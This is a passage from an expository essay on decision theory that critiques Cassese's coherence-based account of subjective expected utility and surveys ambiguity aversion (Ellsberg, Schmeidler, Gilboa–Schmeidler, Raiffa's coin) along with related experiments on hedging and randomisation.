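Cassese suggests that full coherence sometimes requires nothing beyond monotonicity. Ghirardato and colleagues assume that every constant act is available and that V takes every value in an interval. Each gamble then has the same value as some act, and Cassese concludes that simple and full coherence coincide, which does not follow. The person who values every act at its worst consequence is a counterexample if the list contains every act. Their V is monotone and takes every value from 0 to 1. They value half a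 stake on each ticket at 0 and half a stake on a sure £100 at 0.5, although the two gambles have the same utility in both states. The gamble on the tickets has the same value as a sure £0, but the act that matches its utility in each state is a sure £25, which this person values at 0.5. Monotonicity constrains only the values of acts relative to other acts, so it does not guarantee that a gamble has the same value as the act that matches its utility in each state.

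### What a stake is

A gamble that stakes 0.6 on the ticket on One and 0.4 on the ticket on Two looks exactly like a roulette lottery once One has won, because it then attaches 0.6 to £100 and 0.4 to nothing. Cassese concedes that reading it as a roulette lottery makes the gambles objective, contrary to his intention, but replies that even then they are only some of Anscombe and Aumann's acts.

That reply is about the number of gambles, so it doesn't answer the objection, which is about what the weights mean. Leaving part of the stake unused doesn't help either, because we can put the remainder on a sure £0, which adds nothing to the gamble's value under V or u.

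If the stakes are sums of money, the averaging rule requires each extra pound to be worth the same, which is the difficulty de Finetti had with his prices. If they are instead chances of receiving an act, averaging is reasonable for someone who obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but something has to generate those chances, most obviously a roulette wheel.

We can avoid both problems by treating stakes as a way of counting. Comparing half a stake on each ticket with half a stake on a sure £100 and half on a sure £0 then amounts to comparing two lists of acts, one with the two tickets and the other with the sure £100 and the sure £0. Coherence requires that if one list has at least as much total utility as the other in every state, it also has at least as high a total under V. Any stakes that are fractions reduce to such lists, with some acts repeated, and nothing random is involved.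 Scott's condition for comparing events uses similar formal sums, and Cassese calls the framework "extremely appealing".

On this reading Cassese is right that nobody needs to play roulette, but the person now needs a reason to care about totals. An employer whose two agents hold one ticket each might have such a reason. The employer collects a total utility of 1 whichever horse wins, so agents who value their tickets at 0.4 each undervalue the pair. Someone who distrusts the race and will hold only one of the tickets never collects that total, and may see no reason to change their valuation.

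The story about anticipations doesn't supply a reason either. A bet on the ticket on Two pays if the outcome is no better than that ticket, and a bet on the ticket on One pays in all those cases and more. By de Finetti's standard, prices for such bets are acceptable if the bet that pays in more cases doesn't cost less. Prices of 0.16 and 0.36 meet this standard, as do 0.4 and 0.6, so no opponent could make a sure profit from either pair.

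### Taking utility as given

V gets its scale from u, so the source of u matters a great deal. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) explains that the standard Anscombe–Aumann model derives utility from the axioms for objective lotteries. Cassese, by contrast, derives neither u nor V from choices.

This matters because the probability m in the theorem is unique only once V and u are fixed. As the first section showed, swapping the two tickets for £36 and £16 is consistent with a probability of either 0.6 or 0.7 for One, depending on the utility of those sums, and coherence does not settle which probability is right.

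An interviewer could use a wheel to measure u without including it in the acts. In the three-horse example, the possible results were $9, $1, $0 and −$1. With the utilities of the best and worst results fixed at 1 and 0, the interviewer needs only two questions about the wheel, one for $1 and one for $0. Nobody has to think about a roulette lottery whose chances depend on a race, or about whether the wheel or the race comes first. But an interviewer who has a wheel could also match each horse to it directly, which would make the gambles mostly unnecessary.

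Anyone who wants to avoid known chances entirely can use subjective midpoints instead. Cassese considers Ghirardato and colleagues' paper the best attempt at a purely behavioural theory. But measuring midpoints would add acts to his short list, and it requires the further behavioural assumption that preferences are biseparable.

Taking u as given is least of a problem when someone else sets it, as an employer may do for an agent. If a fund tells its manager how to score results, for example, the question is whether the manager's V fits that scoring. Cassese's theory is less suited to finding one person's beliefs and values together. With a shorter list, that person makes many fewer comparisons, but the comparisons were supposed to reveal their utility as well as their beliefs.

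### Utility as the chance of meeting a target

Cassese reads utility as the probability of a disappointed anticipation. This gives utility a scale, which might remove this difficulty, but taken literally it implies strange forecasts. With values of 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1 for £0, the ticket on Two, the ticket on One and £100, the person must give a 40% probability to ending up with the ticket on Two, 20% to the ticket on One and 40% to £100. Nothing about the race supports these probabilities. Someone free to choose from the list would take the £100, so bets on the two tickets would be sure to lose and both tickets would have a utility of zero.

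The idea works better if the uncertain thing is the standard that the outcome has to meet. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, observed that a utility function that rises from 0 to 1 has the same form as a cumulative probability, meaning the probability that an uncertain quantity is no greater than x. They therefore read u(x) as the probability that an uncertain target is at most x. For the person in the example, the target is at most £9 with probability 0.3 and at most £25 with probability 0.5. The act [£25, £9] then meets the target in these cases:

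| | Target at most £9 (30%) | Target above £9 and at most £25 (20%) | Target above £25 (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wins (60%) | Met | Met | Missed |
| Two wins (40%) | Met | Missed | Missed |

If the target is independent of the race, the probability of meeting it is 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.42, which is the act's expected utility.

This gives a reason for coherence that bets on anticipations do not. Since £100 always meets the target and £0 never does, the ticket on either horse meets it exactly when that horse wins. Each ticket's value is therefore the probability that its horse wins, so the two values must add up to one, which rules out 0.36 and 0.16. Averaging then follows from the ordinary rules of probability instead of being a definition.

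The target also explains why differences in utility matter when people compare gambles, but only the order matters when they compare sure prizes. Whether a prize meets the target depends only on which of the two is better. The difference in utility between £9 and £25 is 0.2 because the target has a 0.2 probability of lying between them. Castagnoli and Li Calzi also interpret risk aversion as a belief that low targets are the most likely. With square-root utility, for example, half the probability lies below £25. If the most likely target is the person's current position, utility has the S-shape that psychologists often report, and the person is cautious about gains but seeks risk when facing losses.

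Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, extended the result to Savage's theorem. Anyone who obeys Savage's axioms, with finitely many consequences, acts as if they were maximising the probability of meeting an uncertain target. Bordley and LiCalzi suggest that an interviewer could ask people to draw a curve showing how likely different targets are and then read their utility from the area under it. We cannot tell from someone's choices whether they really have a target, because maximising expected utility and maximising the probability of meeting a target fit the same choices.

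It is also unclear what the target is. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that it could be what the person would get by declining the gamble, a minimum they must reach but know only roughly, or the prize that someone in their position could fairly expect, but they admit that none of these seems completely convincing. In the proof for Savage's theorem, Bordley and LiCalzi build the target from a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, separately from the states. This is a spin of a continuous roulette wheel, so the target interpretation brings back the device that Cassese wanted to remove.

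Only a real target, an amount the person actually needs to reach, avoids this. Suppose they must pay a bill of unknown size, up to £100, and care only about covering it. Their utility for an amount of money is then the probability they give to its covering the bill. The bill serves the same purpose as the second uncertain matter in Grabisch and colleagues' work. The interviewer must still measure the person's belief about the bill, and the bill must be unrelated to the race. Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006) equate this last condition with utility that does not depend on the state.

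Utility also cannot be read as a probability in every case that Cassese's theorem covers. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, but Cassese allows acts of unbounded utility, such as the coin-tossing act with an expected utility of 2. Castagnoli and Li Calzi treat unbounded utility as shorthand for what happens on each limited range of prizes, so the target reading can be kept only by giving up the cases that distinguish Cassese's theorem from its predecessors.

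### Students who bet on their grades

Cassese also defends psychological gambles by appealing to ordinary experience. He thinks that people facing an exam or competition often make a tacit bet with themselves, which softens the frustration of falling short. He cites an experiment on exam grades by Sabater-Grande, Georgantzís and Herranz-Zarzoso (2022), in *Goals and guesses as reference points*.

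The researchers invited 154 students on a microeconomics course at a Spanish university, and 138 agreed to take part. They rolled a die to assign 74 students to a group that could earn money and 64 to a group that could not. Each student chose a target grade three months before the final exam and guessed their actual grade straight after it. For each student in the paid group, the researchers picked either the target or the guess at random. If the actual grade was at least as high as that number, the student received the square of that number in euros, and otherwise nothing. The exam was worth seven points, so the most anyone could win was €49.

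Only 58 students in the paid group and 42 in the unpaid group sat the exam. Their average results, on a scale from 0 to 10, were as follows:

| | Unpaid | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 6.01 | 5.83 |
| Guess after the exam | 5.34 | 5.32 |
| Actual grade | 4.04 | 5.26 |

The groups' goals and guesses did not differ significantly, but the paid students earned higher grades. As a result, the average gap between goal and grade was 1.97 points without payment and 0.58 with it, and the average gap between guess and grade was 1.30 without payment and 0.06 with it. Sabater-Grande and colleagues had expected money to make students guess more carefully, but concluded that it made them work harder instead.

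This is some evidence that people respond to rewards for reaching a standard they chose themselves, but not that people bet with themselves, because the experimenters offered the bets. Every student in both groups stated a goal, so the comparison shows the effect of money, not of having a goal. A student won the bet by doing at least as well as the stated grade, whereas a bet on an act in Cassese's theory pays when the outcome is no better than that act.

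The stated grades don't reveal probabilities either. A student who thought every grade from 0 to 7 equally likely and wanted to maximize average earnings would state about 4.67, despite having only a one-in-three chance of reaching it. The experiment did not measure anyone's utility or test whether anyone's preferences were coherent.

More students dropped out of the unpaid group (34%) than the paid group (22%), which makes the difference in grades harder to interpret, although those who sat the exam had the same average academic record in both groups. *Performance Incentives in Education* (2025), by Campos-Mercade, Thiemann and Wengström, reports the opposite effect. In its field experiment, payments for reaching specific grades lowered university students' performance, especially among weaker students with high assigned goals. Letting students choose their own goals reduced the harm but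 did not eliminate it.

### When expectations change preferences

Cassese also cites Kőszegi and Rabin's *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2006), but expectations play a different role there. In a psychological gamble, an anticipation is a point of comparison for a bet and does not affect how good any outcome is. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people compare what they get with what they recently expected to get, and that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. They also assume that expectations are realistic, so people expect only what they will in fact choose.

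In the main example, a shopper wants a pair of shoes. Suppose that the shoes are worth $100 apart from any expectations, that a gain relative to expectations adds as much value as the thing gained, and that a loss counts three times as much as a gain. If the shopper knows the price in advance and it is between $50 and $200, they will buy if they expect to buy and won't if they expect not to. A shopper who chooses the better of these two plans buys whenever the price is below $100, just as they would without feelings about gains and losses.

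Uncertainty about the price changes this. Suppose the shopper expected the shoes to be either free or far too expensive, and then finds a price in between. If the shopper had thought there was a 20% chance of getting them free, the shopper will pay up to $60. With the same shoes and money at stake, an 80% chance raises the limit to $90, because going home without the shoes feels like more of a loss.

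Such a person's V depends on what they expect, so an interviewer may change the valuation by measuring it. Kőszegi and Rabin make this point about a standard way of measuring what something is worth to a person. The person names a price, the interviewer draws a selling price at random, and the person buys only if the draw is no higher than the named price. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, the price the person names depends on which prices they expect the interviewer to draw.

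Gul (1991), in *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion*, built expectations into the value of the gamble itself. His theory has one more parameter than expected utility, β, and positive values of β produce choices like those in Allais's example. Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2025), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, restate it for acts and for prizes of any kind. They show that the value v of an act is the number at which

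expected elation = (1 + β) × expected disappointment.

Elation is the amount by which the outcome's utility exceeds v, and disappointment is the amount by which it falls short. With β = 0, this is expected utility.

Suppose β = 1, so disappointment counts double, and beliefs and utilities stay as in the running example. For [£25, £9], the equation is 0.6 × (0.5 − v) = 2 × 0.4 × (v − 0.3), which gives v = 0.386 instead of 0.42. The person would swap this act for £14.88 instead of £17.64. Bellini and colleagues show that doubling the odds that the disappointing horse wins gives the same value. They also connect this value with learning, since a running estimate that moves twice as far after a bad surprise as after an equally large good one eventually settles there.

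Gul's theory allows for the disappointment in Cassese's story, and it contradicts full coherence. By the same equation, the ticket on One has a value of 0.429 and the ticket on Two a value of 0.25. Half a stake on each is worth only 0.339, while half a stake on a sure £100 is worth 0.5. If sure sums are on the list, no other choice of V can remove the contradiction, because the person swaps the ticket on One for £18.37 and the ticket on Two for £6.25, and u fixes the values of those sums.

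We could still recover this person's beliefs with a roulette wheel. They would match the ticket on One to a 60% chance of £100 and the ticket on Two to a 40% chance, because in each case the two bets are equally likely to disappoint them.

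## When the weights are not probabilities

Independence, the sure-thing principle and full coherence all rule out a bettor who distrusts the race and values a ticket on either horse exactly as much as a 40% chance of £100. Many people choose this way, often on purpose. Since the 1980s, theorists have looked for axioms that allow such choices without giving up the wheel, the subjective mixtures or the gambles.

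### Ellsberg's urns

The best-known examples come from Daniel Ellsberg, who published them in 1961. One uses two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. The first urn contains 50 of each colour, and nobody knows the mix in the second. You win £100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on, but prefer the first urn in either case. No probability fits these choices, because they imply that red and black from the second urn each have a probability below one half, and the two must sum to one. This preference for known chances is called ambiguity aversion.

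Ellsberg's other example has a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix.

| Ticket | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £100 | £0 | £0 |
| B | £0 | £100 | £0 |
| C | £100 | £0 | £100 |
| D | £0 | £100 | £100 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A has a known one-third chance of winning, and D to C, because D has a known two-thirds chance. But A and B pay the same on yellow, and so do C and D. By the sure-thing principle, a person who prefers A to B must also prefer C to D.

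The bettor who distrusts the race makes the same kind of choice. They value a ticket on either horse at 0.4, so they prefer a 45% chance on the wheel.

### Weights that depend on the order of the prizes

Schmeidler's 1989 theory keeps Fishburn's acts but weakens independence to comonotonic independence, which applies only when the act mixed in is comonotonic with both acts being compared. Two acts are comonotonic if they never move in opposite directions from one state to another, so they cannot hedge each other, as Bastianello and Vergopoulos point out.

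The bettor finds the ticket on One as good as a 40% chance on the wheel. If we mix each equally with the ticket on Two, the bettor values the mixture of the two tickets at 0.5 and the mixture with the wheel at 0.4. This violates full independence but not Schmeidler's version, which doesn't cover this case because the tickets on One and Two move in opposite directions. If we mix each equally with the ticket on One instead, the bettor values both mixtures at 0.4.

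Schmeidler's theorem replaces the probability with a capacity v, which gives larger events at least as much weight but need not be additive. The value of an act is its Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, which adds up utility in layers. Suppose three horses are running, and a person gives each horse a weight of 0.2 and each pair of horses a weight of 0.5. An act pays £100 if One wins, £25 if Two wins and nothing if Three wins. Its utilities are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the person gets at least 0.5 if One or Two wins, and a further 0.5 if One wins. The value is

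0.5 × v(One or Two) + 0.5 × v(One) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35.

Each layer corresponds to a ticket. The act has the same utility in every state as an equal mixture of a ticket on "One or Two" and a ticket on One. These tickets are comonotonic, so by comonotonic independence, the value of the mixture is the average of their values.

In this calculation, One has a weight of 0.2, Two has 0.3 and Three has 0.5. Swapping the prizes for One and Three would swap their weights. The largest weight always goes to the horse with the worst prize, so the person seems to hold different beliefs when evaluating different acts. If v is additive, the weights do not depend on the order of the prizes and the formula is expected utility.

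Comonotonic independence allows people to like unknown chances as well as dislike them. Schmeidler captured dislike with another axiom: if two acts are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either. Given the rest of the theory, this holds exactly when the capacity is convex, meaning that

v(E or F) + v(E and F) ≥ v(E) + v(F)

for all events E and F. The bettor's weights satisfy it, since the two horses have a total weight of 0.8 and "One or Two" has a weight of 1.

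### The worst of several probabilities

Also in 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler published a theory in which a person has a set of probabilities and values each act at its lowest expected utility under any of them. Suppose the bettor's set includes every probability for One from 0.4 to 0.6. The worst case for the ticket on One is a probability of 0.4 for One, and the worst case for the ticket on Two is 0.6 for One, so each ticket is worth 0.4. The act [£25, £9] is worth 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38.

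The axioms are the hedging axiom above, the usual order, continuity and monotonicity axioms, and certainty independence. Certainty independence requires the preference between two acts to stay the same when both are mixed with a third act, but only if the third act is constant. Mixing with a constant act changes an act's expected utility in the same way under every probability, so the same probability still gives the lowest expected utility.

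The worst-case and Choquet formulas always give an act the same value when there are two horses, but they can give different values when there are three. Suppose a bettor hears two tipsters and values each bet using whichever forecast gives it the lower expected utility. The first tipster gives horses One, Two and Three probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second gives them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

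| Bet | First tipster | Second tipster | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket on One | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Ticket on "One or Two" | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Equal mixture of the two tickets | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The tickets are comonotonic, so under Schmeidler's theory the mixture would be worth their average, 0.45. This bettor values it at 0.55 because each ticket does worst under a different tipster's forecast. The tickets therefore hedge each other against a mistaken forecast, even though they rise and fall together across the states.

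Every convex capacity fits both theories, because its Choquet integral is the lowest expected utility among all the probabilities that give each event at least the weight the capacity gives it. Theorists usually credit this fact to Lloyd Shapley, but according to *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles*, B. J. Eisenstadt and G. G. Lorentz had already proved it in 1959.

Certainty independence is still a strong axiom. Ghirardato and Pennesi object that it tightly restricts how a person's attitudes may change as they become richer, and it rules out several later theories of ambiguity aversion.

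### Raiffa's coin

Also in 1961, Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg that a coin would remove the ambiguity. The bettor who distrusts the race prefers a 45% chance on the wheel to a ticket on either horse. But if they can choose the horse, they can toss a fair coin and back One on heads and Two on tails. Whichever horse wins, there is a 50% chance that they backed it. Since 50% is better than 45%, by Raiffa's argument, choosing the wheel is a mistake.

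A common answer is that the bettor cannot stick to the plan. When the coin lands heads, they are about to back One, which is worth 0.4 to them, but they would rather have the 45% chance on the wheel. If they valued the plan at 0.5, they would want to toss the coin again instead of backing One, and again after each later toss, so they would never place a bet.

Ghirardato and Pennesi point out that Raiffa also assumes reversal of order. The coin lands before the race, so the bettor may value the plan at only 0.4, for the same reason that they preferred the colour slip to the mixed slip. The coin is then useless to them, and they can prefer the wheel without inconsistency.

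This defence has a drawback for theorists who use Fishburn's acts. In Schmeidler's theory, and in Gilboa and Schmeidler's, the wheel spins after the race and the bettor must value the mixture at 0.5. So if somebody else agrees to toss the coin after the race and pay accordingly, Raiffa's advice works, and the bettor should gladly accept the offer.

Ghirardato and Pennesi also show that a person's attitude to timing limits their attitude to ambiguity. If someone never prefers their early mixture, made from the equivalent sure sums, to the state-by-state mixture, their V must be concave over subjective mixtures, so they like hedging.

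### Hedging without a coin

Ghirardato and colleagues state both sets of axioms without a roulette wheel. They use subjective mixtures, which are state-by-state averages of utility derived from preferences alone. A biseparable preference satisfies comonotonic independence for these mixtures exactly when it follows the Choquet formula. It satisfies certainty independence and the hedging axiom exactly when it follows the worst-case formula, with a unique closed and convex set of probabilities.

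The bettor prefers a sure £25, the equal subjective mixture of the two tickets, to either ticket. This mixture involves no randomization, so the preference is evidence only of a taste for hedging. Schmeidler's axiom with objective mixtures cannot separate that taste from a taste for randomization, because the person hedges by accepting a random prize.

Ghirardato and Pennesi conclude that a taste for hedging and a taste for randomising are separate traits, and that a person can have one without the other. Here are three people who are each indifferent between the two tickets:

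| | Ticket on either horse | Sure £25 | Coin picks the horse after the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes hedging and the coin | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Likes hedging only | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Likes the coin only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The first person bets as Schmeidler's theory describes. The third thinks the horses are equally likely to win but treats a 50% chance on a coin as if it were a 60% chance.

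For the second person, the coin gives an even chance of £100 whichever horse wins. If they obey Fishburn's monotonicity, they must therefore also value a plain even chance on the wheel at 0.4. They are then indifferent between the wheel and either horse, so they no longer make Ellsberg's choices, though they still like to hedge.

### People who also distort known chances

Dean and Ortoleva build a theory around this possibility in *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*. They start from the idea that the people in Allais's example and those in Ellsberg's may both be pessimists. They cite their own earlier experiment, in which subjects who showed one pattern were significantly more likely to show the other.

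Dean and Ortoleva's main axiom applies the taste for hedging to known chances as well as to horses. Take a lottery that pays £100 if a coin lands heads, and another that pays £100 if it lands tails. If the utility of money is its square root, averaging the two lotteries' utilities for each result of the toss gives 5 either way, which is the utility of a sure £25. Someone who maximises expected utility is indifferent between this £25 and either lottery, but a pessimist about known chances prefers the £25. The axiom requires that if two lotteries or acts are equally good, any such average of them is at least as good. Together with some standard axioms, this implies that the person values acts by the worst of a set of probabilities, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, and lotteries by the worst of a set of distortions of the known chances.

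They use a set of distortions because a single one can depend only on the rank of the prizes. In a lottery with equal chances of $0, $1 and $10,000, the middle prize is almost as bad as the worst, but if it is raised to $9,999, it is almost as good as the best. A single distortion gives the middle prize the same weight in both lotteries, which seems wrong for a pessimist.

In this theory a taste for hedging no longer implies Ellsberg's choices. Dean and Ortoleva describe an urn with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix, and a person who thinks both colours equally likely but underweights known chances. This person would rather have a bet on the urn that pays $10 than an even chance of $10. This can happen even with a wide set of probabilities. A bettor whose probability for One ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, and who squares every known chance, values each ticket at 0.4 but an even chance on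 the wheel at 0.25. They would consider a ticket on either horse as good as a 63% chance on the wheel, so an interviewer who relied on the wheel would conclude that they enjoyed unknown chances.

Ellsberg's choices therefore show that a person is more pessimistic about the urn than about the coin, not how pessimistic they are about either. Dean and Ortoleva add an axiom under which people distort known chances less than unknown ones, which restores the link with Ellsberg. But they do not think everyone should satisfy it, because in some settings people prefer to bet on unknown chances.

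### Whether people want the coin

Dominiak and Schnedler (2009), in *Attitudes towards Uncertainty and Randomization*, tested whether ambiguity aversion goes with a taste for randomising. They found no positive association, and a non-negligible number of ambiguity-averse subjects seemed to dislike randomising. This is awkward for Schmeidler's theory, in which one is a sign of the other, but fits Ghirardato and Pennesi's separation of the two traits.

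Oechssler, Rau and Roomets (2016), in *Hedging and Ambiguity*, made it as easy as they could to hedge with a coin. A bag held 24 marbles, each blue or yellow, in an unknown mix. Each participant named one colour for heads and one for tails, and won €5 if the colour for the side that came up matched the marble drawn. Naming two different colours gave an even chance of winning whatever the marble's colour. The experimenters applied the coin flip to the choices, so participants didn't have to commit to following it. Each participant made only one decision, so they couldn't hedge across questions.

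To test reversal of order, they split 178 people into three groups:

| Group | Order of events |
|---|---|
| 60 people | Decide, draw the marble, toss the coin |
| 58 people | Decide, toss the coin, draw the marble |
| 60 people | Toss the coin under a cup, decide, reveal the coin, draw the marble |

In the first group, only about a third of the participants named two colours, significantly fewer than the half expected from random choice. Neither the second group (p = 0.80) nor the third, whose rate was slightly lower, differed significantly from the first. The decision sheet listed blue first for both questions, which may have encouraged people to name it twice. With 57 new participants and a sheet that made hedging the default, the rate rose from 33% to 44%, but not significantly. The published version, *Hedging, ambiguity, and the reversal of order axiom* (Oechssler, Rau and Roomets, 2019),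 also concludes that reversal of order seems to hold.

This is weak support for the axiom. A comparison between groups of about 60 can easily miss a difference of 15 percentage points, and since few people hedged at all, there was little hedging for the order to affect. The low rate of hedging does not clearly refute Schmeidler's theory either, because the experiment did not measure who was ambiguity-averse, and anyone who thought blue more likely would have been right to name it twice.

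Oechssler and Roomets (2020), in *Savage vs. Anscombe-Aumann*, designed a sharper test, in which some choices are wrong under any theory that uses Anscombe–Aumann acts. Again there was a coin and a bag of 24 blue and yellow marbles, and 124 students at the University of Arizona each chose one of six bets. Three of them were:

| Bet | Heads, blue | Heads, yellow | Tails, blue | Tails, yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
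| Colour | $21 | $0 | $21 | $0 |
| Coin | $20 | $20 | $0 | $0 |
| Mixed | $22 | $0 | $0 | $22 |

The other three were their mirror images, such as a bet on yellow. For 31 of the students, the experimenters swapped the $21 and the $22. The experimenters drew the marble before tossing the coin, as in Fishburn's setup, so the prediction did not depend on reversal of order.

Whichever marble comes out, the mixed bet gives an even chance of $22 or $21, and the coin bet gives an even chance of $20. By monotonicity, nobody should choose the coin bet. More than a third of the students did, and it was the most popular type of bet in the two groups combined.

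Random choice would also have led a third of the students to choose a coin bet, because two of the six bets were coin bets. Oechssler and Roomets reply that mistakes would explain this result only if five-sixths of the students had picked one of the five bets they did not prefer. The students' explanations also made sense. Those who chose a coin bet tended to mention known chances or safety, and to avoid unknown chances in a hypothetical version of Ellsberg's three-colour urn.

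Savage's framework can accommodate these choices by making each combination of coin and marble a separate state. Suppose someone gives heads a weight of 0.5 but gives only 0.2 to the event in which a mixed bet pays. They might fear that blue is unlikely when the coin lands heads and that yellow is unlikely when it lands tails. If the value they place on money is proportional to the amount, the coin bet is worth 10 to them and the mixed bet at most 4.4. Oechssler and Roomets caution that no choice in their experiment could have contradicted Savage's framework, and fewer than 5% of the students discussed the combined outcomes when explaining their choices. Like Schneider and Schonger's results, these are evidence against Fishburn's monotonicity, but they are not evidence that people think in Savage's states.

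Raiffa's coin also affects how experimenters measure ambiguity aversion, because they usually ask several questions and pay out on one at random. Suppose the bettor must choose between a ticket on One and a 45% chance on the wheel, and then between a ticket on Two and the same 45% chance. They choose the wheel twice if they consider each question alone, but if they consider both together, they may notice that choosing both tickets gives them an even chance of £100 whichever horse wins, because the random payment acts as the coin. They would then choose the tickets and look as if they didn't mind unknown chances.

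The results in *Randomize at your own Risk* (Baillon, Halevy and Li, 2022) suggest that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects treated their choices as a single problem in this way, and the other half treated each choice separately. Paying subjects for one randomly selected choice can therefore hide some ambiguity aversion. Ghirardato and Pennesi had argued that the danger comes from a taste for randomising, not from ambiguity aversion itself, so experimenters should ask how common that taste is.

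### Selling at most one bet

Gilboa and Samuelson's fund manager valued two tickets and a sure 0.4 all at 0.4. No single probability fits these values, but the worst-case formula with probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6 does. Gilboa and Samuelson's main theorem gives a test for this more lenient standard. The sceptic must still find a package of trades that loses in every state, but the package may now contain sales of only one act. A set of probabilities that justifies all the values exists exactly when there is no such package.

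One direction is easy to prove. Suppose the values are worst-case expected utilities over some set of probabilities, and take the probability in the set that gives the act being sold its lowest expected utility. At this probability, the sale breaks even on average and every purchase at least breaks even, because an act's worst-case value never exceeds its expected utility. The package therefore doesn't lose on average, so it can't lose in every state. For the converse, Gilboa and Samuelson return to their debate, now with a sceptic who may call any act overvalued but only one act undervalued.

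The sceptic's earlier package made the manager sell half of each ticket, which is no longer allowed. If the manager sells only the ticket on the first state for 0.4, they gain 0.4 whenever the second state occurs. To cancel this gain, the sceptic needs the manager to buy something that loses in the second state. No such purchase exists, because the ticket on the second state costs 0.4 and pays 1 there, and the sure act always breaks even.

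The test still constrains the bettor's valuations. If they value the ticket on One at 0.4, they must value [£25, £9] at 0.38. If they said 0.42 instead, the sceptic would make them buy that act for 0.42 and sell a fifth of a ticket on One for 0.08. The package costs 0.34 and pays 0.3 whichever horse wins. If they said 0.36, the opposite trades would lose them 0.02.

The bettor would not accept these trades. They would want 0.6 to take on the risk of paying out on One, since One's probability may be that high. The package serves only to check whether the list of values is consistent with some set of probabilities.

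### Coherence for simple gambles only

Cassese reaches the same two models by weakening full coherence. The bettor violates full coherence by valuing half a stake on each ticket at 0.1 less than half a stake on a sure £100.

Cassese allows such a shortfall if we can attribute it to a cost c(θ), which is never negative. If the gamble θ is worth at least as much as η in every state, then

V(θ) + c(θ) ≥ V(η).

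For the bettor, a cost of 0.1 for half a stake on each ticket is enough. Cassese then chooses a class of simple gambles that must cost nothing. The two theorems differ in the size of this class, and both assume the continuity axiom that rules out bubbles.

In Theorem 3, a simple gamble may have stakes on a sure £100 and on at most one other act. V and u satisfy this limited coherence exactly when V assigns every act its lowest expected utility over a single set of probabilities. The reason resembles Schmeidler's hedging axiom. A full stake on a sure £25 is a simple gamble, and it is worth the same in every state as half a stake on each ticket. V must therefore assign the £25 at least as much value as the two half stakes together. It can assign the half stakes less because they are not a simple gamble.

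With finitely many acts and states, this is Gilboa and Samuelson's test in different notation. The single uncertain act in a simple gamble corresponds to the one act on sale, and the acts in the other gamble correspond to the purchases. The sure £100 always breaks even, so it can go on either side.

Theorem 4 uses a larger class of simple gambles, those whose acts are all comonotonic. Limited coherence then holds exactly when V follows the Choquet formula with a convex capacity. The proof divides an act into layers, each a ticket on an event. These tickets rise and fall with the act, so both the act and the gamble on its layers are simple, and V must assign them the same value.

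Convexity follows from comparing two gambles on the three-horse race. The first splits a stake evenly between a ticket for "One or Two" and a ticket for "Two or Three". The second splits it evenly between a ticket for Two and a sure £100. Both are worth 1 if Two wins and 0.5 otherwise. The acts in the second gamble are comonotonic, so it is simple and must be worth at least as much as the first. With weights of 0.2 for each horse and 0.5 for each pair, the second gamble is worth 0.6 and the first 0.5.

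The bettor with two tipsters satisfies Theorem 3 but not Theorem 4. They value half a stake on One and half a stake on "One or Two" at 0.45, but an act with the same utility in every state at 0.55. The tickets are comonotonic, so Theorem 4 doesn't allow a cost to explain the difference.

If we drop the continuity axiom, the worst-case formula gains an extra term for acts with unbounded utility, like the bubble under full coherence. Limited coherence still implies the formula, but the converse no longer holds.

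### Whether the gap is a cost of complexity

Cassese describes c as the cost of complexity. On this reading, the bettor values half stakes on two tickets at less than one would expect from their consequences, because people find a gamble on several acts harder to assess than a single act. Ambiguity aversion would then be partly a reluctance to deal with complicated bets.

The theorems do not support this reading over any other. To derive a cost function from the worst-case formula in the proof of Theorem 3, Cassese defines a gamble's cost as the difference between the value the formula gives to its combined consequences and the value V gives to the gamble. Everyone who follows the formula therefore has a cost function, whatever their reason for following it. The theory has no separate measure of complexity.

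The reading also has trouble explaining why the bettor departs from expected utility by valuing a ticket on One and a ticket on Two at 0.4 each. A single ticket is a simple gamble and carries no complexity penalty, so complexity cannot lower either value. If the horses were the red and black halves of a fair wheel, the two half stakes would be just as complicated, but most people would value each ticket at 0.5 and there would be no gap. The same comparison applies to Ellsberg's urns, since a bet on red is equally simple whichever urn it comes from.

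People who like unknown chances are a further difficulty for Cassese's scheme. Suppose someone values the tickets at 0.6 and 0.5. They value half a stake on each at 0.55, more than the 0.5 they give to half a stake on a sure £100. Because costs can't be negative, the scheme can fit this person only by assigning a cost of at least 0.05 to the sure £100, which can hardly be the more complicated gamble.

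Complexity may still matter for some people. Most of Oechssler, Rau and Roomets's participants ignored an easy hedge, perhaps in some cases because they did not notice that two bets on different colours would cancel out. This would explain why people fail to value a pair of tickets properly, but not why they undervalue each ticket. To test Cassese's interpretation, an experimenter could offer the same gambles on a fair wheel and on a race, and see whether the people who make more mistakes with the wheel also show larger gaps on the race.

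## When the value of a prize depends on the state

Theories such as Schmeidler's do not require the weights on events to add up. But like the other methods described so far, they assume that £100 is worth as much to the person if One wins as if Two wins. Without this assumption, the choices of someone who maximises expected utility are consistent with almost any belief about the race.

### One set of choices, many probabilities

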